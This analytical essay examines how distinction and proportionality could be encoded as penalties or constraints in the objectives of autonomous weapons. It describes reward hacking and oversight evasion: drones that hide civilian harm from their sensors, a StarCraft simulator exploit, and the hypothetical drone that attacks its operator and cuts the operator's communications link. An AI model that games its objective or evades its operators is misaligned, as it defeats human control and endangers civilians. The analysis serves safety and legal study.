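# Distinction and Proportionality as Constraints or Reward Terms in Weapon Objectives

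## What do the two rules require, and what does a weapon optimise?

Distinction and proportionality are two rules of international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Distinction determines whom and what they may attack. Proportionality limits the harm to civilians that they may knowingly cause when attacking an otherwise lawful target. The usual written source for both rules is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also list both as rules of customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

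Engineers who build a weapon that chooses its own actions must express distinction and proportionality in a form a computer can calculate. Such a weapon pursues a mission objective, typically a number that the engineers want to be large. They can include the rules as a deduction from that number, as a limit on what the weapon may do to raise it, or as a check that blocks an action at the last moment. It is an open question whether the choice among these forms prevents unlawful behaviour or only changes where it occurs.

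### The treaty text

Under the basic rule in Article 48 of the Protocol, the parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51(2) adds that neither the civilian population nor individual civilians may be the object of attack. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. Combatants who have surrendered, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, may not be attacked either.

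Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes "an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A bridge can meet this test on the day an armoured column needs it and no longer meet it a month later.

The proportionality rule is in Article 51(5)(b), which classes a disproportionate attack as one kind of indiscriminate attack. It prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack may have been lawful even if it caused far more harm than anyone could have expected, or unlawful even if it hurt nobody.

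Article 57 turns the rules into duties for the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and they must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. They must also minimise that harm even when it would not be excessive. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent partway through that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is especially relevant to a weapon that acts for minutes or hours after launch with nobody steering it.

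### Two different logical shapes

Suppose a commander could end a siege by deliberately killing the family of the enemy general. This would be unlawful however large the military advantage. Article 51(1) requires the parties to observe the protection of civilians "in all circumstances", and Article 57(5) adds that nothing in the article on precautions may be read as authorising an attack on civilians. If the same commander instead wants to bomb the general's headquarters, knowing that several cleaners inside will die, the attack can be lawful, depending on how many cleaners would die and how much the headquarters matters militarily.

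So distinction sorts possible targets into two groups, and no amount of military advantage moves a target from one group to the other. Proportionality cannot even be stated without the advantage, because it is a comparison. Written schematically, with $a$ for the anticipated advantage and $h$ for the expected incidental harm:

- distinction: attack only if the target is a lawful one, whatever $a$ is;
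- proportionality: attack only if $h$ is not excessive in relation to $a$.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models handle military decisions, quotes the US Defense Department's law-of-war manual, under which objects "are either military objectives or they are not". This applies even to an object with both civilian and military uses. If the object is a military objective, the loss of its civilian use counts as harm to weigh under proportionality.

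Military advantage also appears in distinction, in the second half of the test for objects. There it is used to decide whether a building is a military objective, and is not weighed against civilian harm. The treaty has no such test for persons. The line between lawful and unlawful targets may be sharp in law, but the attacker's knowledge of which side a target falls on is uncertain.

Both rules address people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* cites the law professor Marco Sassòli's remark that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law", so "the weapon broke the law" is shorthand for a claim about the people who designed, launched or failed to stop it. States disagree about how much follows from this. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes two camps. One holds that the law is concerned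 only with effects, which would permit any mix of humans and machines whose expected results are lawful. The other holds that the law also requires human beings to evaluate and judge. If the first camp is right, the way engineers encode the rules matters a great deal and might in principle be enough to satisfy the law. Even an encoding that performed very well would not be enough by itself if the second camp is right.

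### Reward, cost and constraint

In an invented example, a drone with one missile patrols a district for up to two hours, looking for mobile rocket launchers. The *state* is everything that matters for its next decision: its position, its fuel, the time and what its sensors have picked up. An *action* is something it can do next, such as flying to another street, taking a second look, firing or returning to base. A *policy* maps what the drone observes to an action. The *reward* is a score, and here the drone gains ten points for destroying a launcher and loses a tenth of a point for every minute in the air.

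In reinforcement learning, a simulator runs the mission a very large number of times, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever led to higher scores. A planning system looks ahead and computes good actions directly. Either way the aim is a policy $\pi$ that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at time $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything left to chance.

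Nothing in this formula concerns civilians. Suppose one launcher stands in a school yard and another in an open field twenty minutes further on. Each is worth ten points, but the longer flight loses two points, so the best policy fires into the school yard. To change that, the designers need a second number, the *cost* $c(s_t, a_t)$, for instance the civilian deaths they expect from each action. Its expected total is $J_C(\pi)$. They can subtract the cost from the reward with some penalty weight $\lambda$, and maximise $J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$. Or they can leave the reward alone and impose a *constraint*, maximising $J_R(\pi)$ only among policies for which $J_C(\pi)$ is at most a limit $d$. The last-moment check instead removes "fire" from the available actions whenever some condition fails.

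Published air-combat research gives real examples of such objectives. *BVR Sim* (2026), a training environment for fighting beyond visual range, adds up separately weighted terms for tracking geometry, altitude, missile launches and their outcomes, survival, and winning or losing. None covers civilian harm, which is unsurprising for a simulated fight between aircraft. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately makes the penalty for hitting the boundary of the combat area so heavy that an agent that does so after shooting down two opponents finishes with a negative score. This in effect decides how many kills a boundary violation is worth, and anyone who puts a rule into a reward as a penalty has to make a similar decision.

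### Specification gaming

The trouble with objectives like these is that a policy optimises the reward actually implemented, not what its designer intended, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In one of its examples, a drone rewarded for providing coverage to users on the ground hovers close to them while its battery runs dangerously low. The book also reports Skalse and co-workers' formal definition, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, meaning what people actually care about. The broader term is specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective or rule in a way that defeats its purpose.

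A well-documented case comes from simulated combat. In 2019 Samvelyan and colleagues introduced a research challenge based on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each learning agent controls an army unit and the agents must coordinate to beat an opposing team. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a catalogue of such incidents, includes the researchers' recollection of an early result. The agents scored well, but when the researchers watched them, they found that the units had run out of the area the learning system controlled. The game's built-in AI then took over the units, fought fairly competently and won the battles. The agents had learned one easy manoeuvre instead of the tactics and coordination the researchers were trying to teach.

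The catalogue classifies this as an exploit of the simulator's boundaries, but notes that it would have been classified as a flaw in the reward function if the researchers had responded by penalising the handover. The label therefore depends on how the researchers fixed the problem, even though the behaviour is the same. This matters when comparing penalties with constraints, because the flaw is often a mismatch between everything the designers specified and what they wanted, rather than a fault in one component.

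### When the rule is a legal one

A weapon cannot evaluate "civilian" or "excessive" directly, so it evaluates an encoded test, a measurable condition that stands in for the legal rule. A lawful-looking unlawful solution is behaviour that passes every encoded test but still breaks a rule that one of the tests stands in for. Because the law binds people, the weapon's behaviour can be taken to break a rule if a person who knew what the policy was doing and launched the weapon anyway would be breaching that rule.

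Suppose the patrol drone's designers let it fire only if its camera counts no more than two bystanders near the launcher. During training, the policy learns to approach low from the north, where a wall blocks the camera's view of the school yard. The count drops to zero and the drone fires, even though there are as many children in the yard as before. Distinction can fail in the same way. If the simulator awards the ten points whenever the image classifier labels the destroyed vehicle a launcher, training favours any viewing angle from which the classifier mislabels a water tanker as one.

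This differs from a malfunction, such as a cracked lens or a crash in the counting software, because every part in the school yard worked as designed. It also differs from a lawful mistake. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a legal defence of autonomous weapons, describes the Rendulic Rule, which dates from a war-crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, a court judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. An attacker who hits a family sheltering in a cellar that nobody had reason to suspect has made a mistake but has not broken the law. In the drone's case the information was available, but training had rewarded the policy for flying where the camera would miss it.

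An outside observer may not be able to tell from a single strike which of these happened, but the remedies differ. Maintenance can fix a cracked lens, and better intelligence can reveal an unsuspected cellar, but more training may make the approach behind the wall more common, since it earned points every time. The people in charge also cannot plead ignorance indefinitely. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using an autonomous weapon would most likely be unlawful in itself if its users cannot sufficiently foresee its behaviour and effects.

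The hardest borderline case is a weapon whose users know it will select some civilians as targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives an example in which an enemy command centre usually has between five and ten civilians inside, and up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a bomb that kills everyone in the building, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will probably shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The question is whether the attacker breaches distinction by using the drone.

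According to the article, an attacker who uses a drone that cannot tell a cleaner from a colonel against a command centre does not breach distinction. The object of the attack is the command centre, and the attacker can direct the drone at it more tightly than a bomb, which cannot tell the two people apart either. The drone also commits no breach when it fires at the cleaner, because it is not an agent and only executes a process that a person started. The article adds that the duty to minimise harm even obliges the attacker to prefer the drone, since it would kill fewer civilians.

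The argument is sound on error rates, since an expected number of misidentifications does not by itself make an attack unlawful. It is weaker on what counts as the attack. If each shot is an attack, an individual civilian is the object of some of them. Bruun and colleagues report a similar unresolved dispute over whether the "specific military objective" of an autonomous weapon can be a whole class of targets or must be a single target. More important here, the article's conclusion depends on weapons being reliable enough for commanders to make defensible forecasts of what they will do, and optimisation can undermine that reliability. Suppose training rewards the drone for every "armed person" it stops, as identified by its own classifier. Each mop misread as a rifle then earns a reward, and the policy may drift towards the angles and lighting in which mops look most like rifles. The earlier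 measurement of three to five deaths would then no longer be a reliable forecast.

### What weapons do today

Public descriptions suggest that most autonomous weapons in service do not learn in this way. Bruun and colleagues define autonomous weapons as ones that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention, and say they run on preprogrammed target profiles. Typical examples are a missile that homes in on radio emissions and a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* says that the vast majority of these weapons, in use or under development, are for use against equipment, not people.

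Publicly known work on learning by reward is furthest along in flying fighter aircraft. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) found that air-to-air combat, especially dogfighting, was the most frequent learning task in its field. DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited eight companies to build dogfighting agents for a simulated tournament, the AlphaDogfight Trials. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry, which switched between several policies, each specialised for a different part of the fight.

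DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, a modified F-16 known as the X-62A VISTA. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights, as Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

The tests since then have widened the range of tasks:

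- In 2025 agents flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin, which built them, writes in *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) that their training took hours and covered billions of simulated missions.
- In April 2026 agents using data from an infrared sensor made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). In the intercepts that Lockheed Martin described, the agent steered the jet into position against a live T-38.
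- In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted standard F-16 with a pilot aboard. The next phase is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft.

An Air Force flight test engineer told Aerospace America that, during the missile-evasion flights, an agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose over, so that the crew floated out of their seats. The agent was not gaming its objective, since its task was to evade the missile. But it had learned, in a simplified and randomised simulation, a solution that the fighter pilots did not recognise.

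None of these flights involved a weapon that learns whom to attack. The adversary was specified in advance as a T-38, another F-16 or a simulated missile, so nobody had to judge whether it was a civilian. The limits that engineers have tested on the X-62A don't require that judgement either. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the jet within safe limits. The software passed all 14 test points, including some in which a human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. An aircraft can measure whether it is within its flight limits, but it has no instrument that measures whether a target is civilian.

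Lockheed Martin, DARPA and the Air Force do not disclose the agents' training reward in their public accounts of these flights, and they describe no role for the agents in deciding what is a lawful target. The public record does not show whether any armed force, in a classified programme or elsewhere, has used rewards to train a weapon to choose human targets.

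## What goes wrong when unlawful harm is only a penalty?

The simplest way to bring civilian harm into a weapon's objective is to multiply its cost $c$ by a penalty weight $\lambda$ and subtract the result from the reward. The designers train for the policy that maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Once the designers subtract the penalty for unlawful harm, the training algorithm works with a single number. A score of four could mean a small gain that harmed nobody or a large gain that killed people.

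Suppose a drone with several missiles is hunting rocket launchers. The cost is the number of civilian deaths expected from an action, and $\lambda$ is 3. Counting deaths puts no price on wrecking an empty civilian building, so the designers add a fixed penalty of 20 for attacking any civilian object. The drone can wait, or it can do one of three things:

- Option B is to hit a launcher in an open field.
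- Option C is to hit a more valuable launcher beside a block of flats. Assume that the two deaths expected there would be excessive for this target, so that the attack would be disproportionate.
- Option D is to destroy an empty house that belongs to relatives of a launcher crew, which would bring the crew out of hiding. The house is a civilian object, so distinction forbids the attack.

| Option | Mission value | Penalty | Score |
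|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: launcher in a field | 6 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 5.7 |
| C: launcher beside flats | 10 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 |
| D: civilian house | 12 | 20 | −8 |

The drone picks B, which is lawful, but it avoids C only because B scores higher. If the launcher in the field drives away, C's score of 4 beats the 0 for waiting, and the drone carries out a disproportionate attack with the same penalty weight as before. It would wait instead only if $\lambda$ were above 5.

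Now suppose that more crews are hiding nearby, so that destroying the house is worth 30 instead of 12. D then scores 10, and the drone destroys the house, though the house is no more a military objective than before. The value rises to 30 without anyone setting it by hand, because an action's value includes the rewards it makes possible later, and destroying the house brings several launchers into the open.

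### Someone has to set the price

If unlawful harm is only a penalty, a large enough mission reward can outweigh it. In the example, a civilian death subtracts three points and the destruction of a civilian house subtracts twenty, so the best policy accepts either harm whenever the mission gains more points than the harm subtracts.

A penalty roughly fits the proportionality rule, which compares expected harm $h$ with anticipated advantage $a$. Under the formula, an attack scores higher than waiting when $a > \lambda h$. The penalty also fits the duty in Article 57 to minimise civilian harm even when that harm would not be excessive. If the drone can reach the launcher in the field by a route that endangers nobody, that route scores 6 instead of 5.7, so training favours it.

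Distinction does not depend on $a$, but the formula subtracts 20 from the value of destroying the house and compares the result with the alternatives. With B available, the drone attacks the house if destroying it is worth more than 25.7. A higher penalty would raise this threshold but not remove it.

Even for proportionality, the price has to be right. Option C gains five points for each expected death, which is more than the three points a death costs, so its score is positive although the attack is unlawful by assumption. Raising $\lambda$ to 6 would make waiting better than C. It would also make waiting better than an attack worth 5 with one expected death, which a commander might reasonably consider lawful. (Whether deaths and military advantage belong on one scale at all is a further problem.)

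The weight of civilian harm relative to mission value can also change without anybody touching $\lambda$. Suppose the engineers responsible for mission performance double every mission value to speed up training. B now scores 11.7 and C scores 14, so the drone attacks the launcher beside the flats. The doubling keeps the targets in the same order of mission value, but it halves the weight of a civilian life relative to a launcher. A lawyer's approval of $\lambda = 3$ would therefore do very little to limit the drone's behavior unless it also covered the scale of the reward.

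The treaty doesn't specify how large the penalty should be, so someone has to set it before anyone knows which targets the drone will encounter. A commander, by contrast, judges the particular attack being considered.

### Learning the judgement from experts

Designers who don't want to pick a number could collect expert judgements and train a system to reproduce them. Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands tried this on a very small scale in two papers for a 2026 conference on cyber warfare, *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* and *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*.

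Each scenario in these papers combines four features. Injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent, which makes 54 possible scenarios. The agent answers "proportional" or "disproportional", gains 10 points if its answer matches an expert rule and loses 10 if it doesn't. Maathuis ran each algorithm twice, once counting only physical injuries and once counting psychological harm as well.

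She compared three learning algorithms:

- Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated long-run score for each answer in each scenario, and adjusts an entry after every attempt. It got all 54 scenarios right in both versions. With physical injuries only, 34 were proportional and 20 disproportional, and with psychological harm the split was 32 to 22.
- SARSA keeps a similar table, but updates it using the answer the agent actually gives next instead of the best one available. It got about 44% right, and about 41% with psychological harm.
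- PPO adjusts the probability of each answer directly, in steps of limited size. It needed several hundred rounds of training and then got everything right in both versions.

Oddly, SARSA did worse than an agent that always answered "proportional", which would get 34 of the 54 scenarios right, or 63%. Maathuis reports that SARSA's reward levelled off at +48 per round of training, close to PPO's +52, although an agent that is wrong more than half the time should lose points overall. She attributes the low accuracy to biased updates and too little exploration, but that doesn't explain the high reward. A fault in the code or the scoring seems at least as likely.

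The origin of the expert rule is also unclear. Maathuis cites a 2018 work with two co-authors as "2018b", but that label refers to an ontology of cyber operations in one paper's reference list and to a model of the effects of cyber warfare in the other's. Neither paper states which of the 54 scenarios count as disproportionate, so a lawyer could not check the rule.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Maathuis tested the agents on the same 54 scenarios they had practised on. An agent could succeed by memorising the answer to each one. She acknowledges possible overfitting in the PPO paper, and leaves noisy or incomplete information to future work. The agents' answers also had no effect on what happened next, because the program drew each new scenario at random.

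For a weapon, the most important omission from these experiments is a reward for destroying targets. Without one, the agents have no reason to prefer the answer "proportional". If that answer released a missile and earned ten points, a wrong answer could score higher than a correct one. The agents also received the four features ready-made, whereas a drone that chooses its own flight path can affect its sensor readings, and might learn to approach from wherever expected deaths come out as "low". The experiments don't test distinction either, because the target in every scenario is lawful by assumption.

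The papers show that standard algorithms can learn a small, complete and fixed table of judgements, but they do not test how well those judgements would hold up against a competing reward.

### Prices and sanctions

Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about whether a legal penalty is a price. Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) tried to reconcile the two views. *The Carrot and the Stick*, a 1985 piece in the journal *Regulation*, summarizes his argument that a price is what people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. *Prices and Sanctions?*, a teaching page from Living Economics, contrasts parking fines, which many drivers regard as the price of a convenience, with fines for drunk driving, which punish something nobody should do at all.

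Cooter connects prices and sanctions to different patterns of behaviour. A price makes the cost rise smoothly with the activity, so people weigh a little more of the activity against a little more cost, and many of them respond when the price changes. A sanction makes the cost jump at the legal line. The jump is usually larger than needed to deter people, so few of them are nearly undecided, and moving the line affects their behaviour more than changing the size of the penalty.

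He also has a rule for choosing between sanctions and prices. Officials should use sanctions when they know what behaviour they want but cannot measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. Distinction calls for a sanction by this test, because the permitted number of attacks directed at civilians is zero. Proportionality seems better suited to a price, but only if the weapon can estimate harm well, which is hard to do in war.

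The fixed penalty of 20 for attacking the house does not deter the drone when the house is worth 30, because the attack still adds 10 to its score. The penalty resembles a sanction only in that it applies in full as soon as the drone breaks the rule. A driver may stay sober because drunk driving is wrong, whatever the fine, but the drone's policy depends only on the total score, so the penalty deters it only if it is large enough.

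According to the *Regulation* summary, a price depends on the harm and not on the actor's state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on the state of mind and may not vary with the harm. A penalty that counts deaths is a price in this sense. If the drone deliberately kills two relatives of an enemy general, the penalty is six points, the same as for the two residents who die beside the launcher in option C. Under the principle of distinction, these are fundamentally different acts. The designers can add a separate penalty for aiming at civilians, but then they have to infer from the drone's behaviour what it was aiming at.

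Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied what happens when people can pay for breaking a rule. They recorded how often parents were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels, then a little under three dollars, for each child whose parents came ten minutes or more late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. Averaging the published figures gives these numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

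| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 (fine in force) | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres dropped it. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the contract left the consequences of lateness vague, and that parents inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), who revisited the study, describe a different explanation often drawn from it: the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy and displaced their sense of obligation.

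It would be a mistake to conclude that a penalty could make a weapon more dangerous in the same way. A policy trained on a fixed reward has no sense of obligation to lose. If training really finds the best policy, a higher penalty weight can never increase the cost the system records, and the proof is short. Let $\pi$ be the best policy at weight $\lambda$ and $\pi'$ the best at a higher weight $\lambda'$. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

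$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi) \ge J_R(\pi') - \lambda J_C(\pi')$$

$$J_R(\pi') - \lambda' J_C(\pi') \ge J_R(\pi) - \lambda' J_C(\pi)$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling the rewards leaves $(\lambda' - \lambda)\big(J_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi')\big) \ge 0$. Since $\lambda'$ is larger than $\lambda$, the recorded cost under $\pi'$ is no higher than under $\pi$.

Once the day-care centres put a price on lateness, parents could pay it whenever the extra time was worth more to them. An optimising weapon is in a similar position from the start, since it can incur the penalty for unlawful harm whenever the mission is worth more. Gneezy and Rustichini think it easy to imagine that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late. How far a very large $\lambda$ would prevent unlawful harm depends on how much the mission can be worth.

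### Harm that comes late or goes unrecorded

The proof is about recorded cost, and a weapon's records can be late or incomplete. Gneezy and Rustichini note that, according to the psychological literature, punishment works best when it is certain and immediately follows the act. The parents in Haifa were sure that staff would notice a late pickup. A penalty inside a reward function may be neither certain nor immediate, and the effect on the best policy can be calculated.

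A delayed penalty counts for less because reinforcement learning usually discounts the future. The designers multiply a reward or penalty that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Maathuis used 0.9 in her experiments. Suppose the drone gets its ten points for the launcher beside the flats at once, but the simulator subtracts the penalty for the two deaths only when a damage assessment arrives twenty steps later. Since $0.9^{20}$ is about 0.12, the penalty of 6 shrinks to about 0.7. Option C then scores about 9.3, while B can never score more than 6, so the drone fires beside the flats. If the simulated mission ends before the assessment arrives, the deaths don't reduce the score.

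Designers can fix this by penalizing expected deaths at the moment the drone fires. This is also closer to the law, since proportionality concerns what an attacker expects. But the penalty is then only as accurate as the forecast. Penalizing deaths after they happen at least allows the simulator to correct a bad forecast.

Incomplete records are harder to deal with. The system registers a violation when the harm enters the number used to train or guide the drone, whether or not a court or an investigator later finds out. If this happens with probability $p$, a penalty of size $K$ reduces the expected score by only $pK$. Option C overtakes B once the system registers fewer than about 72% of the deaths, because $10 - 6p$ is then more than 5.7. Option D, at its original value of 12, overtakes B when the chance of registering the attack on the house falls below about 32%.

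Dividing the penalty by $p$ corrects for unregistered violations as long as $p$ stays constant. If the system registers half of all violations, for example, doubling the penalty makes the expected penalty what the designers intended. But the drone affects $p$ through its choice of route, altitude and camera angle, as when it approaches the school yard from behind a wall.

Suppose a drone can lower the chance that the system registers its attack on the house from 100% to 20%. With a penalty of 20, this raises D's score from −8 to 8, enough to beat B. With a penalty of 200, D would still score −28, and the drone would have to lower the chance of detection to about 3% for D to beat B. But if the drone is going to attack anyway, each percentage point by which it lowers that chance now raises its score by ten times as much. A heavier penalty therefore deters more of the harm that the system can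 detect, but it also increases the reward for keeping harm undetected. Which effect matters more depends on how much control the drone has over what its sensors record, which the choice of $\lambda$ does not affect.

### One patch after another

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator gave the final "go" or "no-go". According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Hamilton said that training had reinforced the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator because a "no-go" got in the way. In his account, after the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

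No such test took place. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment, which came from outside the military according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). The Air Force denied running any such simulation, though Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible. The story illustrates how one penalty can lead to the next, but it is not evidence of how trained drones behave.

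In the story, the drone can earn points for destroying a missile site even when the operator would have refused permission, so it can score more by preventing the refusal from arriving. The trainers penalized killing the operator but not destroying the tower. They could add a penalty for the tower, but the drone could still fly behind a hill where the radio signal doesn't reach. A penalty for losing contact would cover both cases, though it would also punish a drone whose signal the enemy had jammed.

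The trainers could instead change the reward so that destroying a site earns points only after an explicit "go". The drone would then gain nothing by cutting the operator off. But it could still earn more points by making a "go" more likely, for example by choosing a camera angle that leaves the bystanders out of the picture.

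## Does a constraint do anything a large penalty cannot?

If designers set the penalty for each unit of civilian harm, how much harm the weapon causes depends on the reward for its missions. A constraint lets them limit the harm directly, and the training algorithm finds the penalty that keeps the weapon within that limit.

### The constrained problem

The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has the same ingredients as the patrol drone's problem (states, actions and rewards), plus the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with a limit $d$. With a single cost, the task is

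$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy as feasible if it respects every limit, and the best policy as the feasible one with the highest reward. When there are few states and the designers know all the probabilities, linear programming can find this policy exactly. A drone that flies by camera has far too many states for that, so its designers have to train a policy instead.

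Options B and C from the earlier example are enough to show how a constraint behaves. Suppose every mission offers both and the drone has one missile. As before, B (the launcher in the field) is worth 6 points with 0.1 expected deaths, and C (the launcher beside the flats) is worth 10 points with 2. The designers limit expected deaths to an average of 0.5 per mission. If the drone picks C with probability $p$, the limit requires

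$$2p + 0.1(1-p) \le 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le \frac{0.4}{1.9} = \frac{4}{19} \approx 21\%$$

The reward is $6 + 4p$, so the best policy uses the whole allowance. It picks C at random in about one mission in five and earns 6.84 points on average, where B alone would earn 6. The attack beside the flats is disproportionate by assumption, so this policy respects its limit and still carries out an unlawful attack in 21% of missions. (Whether a limit on the average can stand in for a legal rule about each attack is a question of its own.)

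The penalty that matches this limit is the one at which B and C score the same. Setting $6 - 0.1\lambda = 10 - 2\lambda$ gives $\lambda = 4/1.9 \approx 2.105$. At any lower fixed penalty, the drone always picks C. Between 2.105 and 60 it always picks B, and above 60 it waits, because B then scores less than waiting. At exactly $4/1.9$, B, C and every mixture of them score about 5.79, so maximizing the score does not favor the mixture with 4/19 over the others.

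The constraint copes much better than a fixed penalty with changes in mission value. If C's value rises to 100 points, the penalty weight at which B and C tie rises to 94/1.9, or about 49.5. A drone with a fixed penalty weight of 3 would now attack beside the flats in every mission, killing an average of two civilians each time. Under the constraint, the best policy still picks C with probability 4/19. Doubling all the original mission values halves the relative weight of a civilian life under a fixed penalty. Under the constraint, the same change doubles the weight at which B and C tie to 4.21 and leaves the policy unchanged. The constraint has this advantage only if the designers retrain the drone after the values change.

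### How training finds the price

Most methods turn the constrained problem back into a penalty problem, using an expression called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the best policy is exactly the one that the ordinary penalty formula would give. The difference is that the algorithm keeps changing $\lambda$:

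1. Start with some value of $\lambda$, often 0.
2. Train the policy for a while on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never below zero: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha (J_C - d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.
5. Go back to step 2.

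The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls $\lambda$ "a learned price of constraint violation". For the drone, with $\alpha = 1$ and the assumption that training finds the best policy each time, the first six rounds go like this:

| Round | λ | Score of B | Score of C | Choice | Expected deaths | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 10 | C | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5.85 | 7 | C | 2 | 3.0 |
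| 3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4 | B | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.74 | 4.8 | B | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.78 | 5.6 | B | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 5.82 | 6.4 | C | 2 | 3.3 |

From round 6 the pattern repeats every nineteen rounds, with four rounds of attacks beside the flats (C) and fifteen in the field (B), so the long-run share of C is 4/19. But no single round's policy mixes B and C in that proportion, because within a round the drone always picks the same option. If the engineers stop at round 5 and install the current policy, they get a drone that always picks B, whereas stopping at round 6 gives them one that always picks C and causes four times the permitted harm.

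In practice the swings are messier, since each round of training changes the policy only slightly. $\lambda$ keeps rising while the policy catches up, and then overshoots. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The usual $\lambda$ is a running total of past excesses, so it reacts slowly. They added one term that responds to the size of the current excess and another that responds to how fast the constrained quantity is changing, and this damped the swings on a benchmark of simulated robots.

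Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a more elaborate controller and reports less oscillation, though only in simulation. The classic update and Stooke's are, in form, special cases of this controller.

The relative speed of the policy and penalty-weight updates matters too. In his 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions. The policy settled on the right mixture of actions when the penalty weight changed faster than the policy, but when the policy changed faster, it kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. According to Szepesvári, nearly all the papers on learning in CMDPs that use two speeds have them the wrong way round, although he had not seen a complete proof for his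 own version either.

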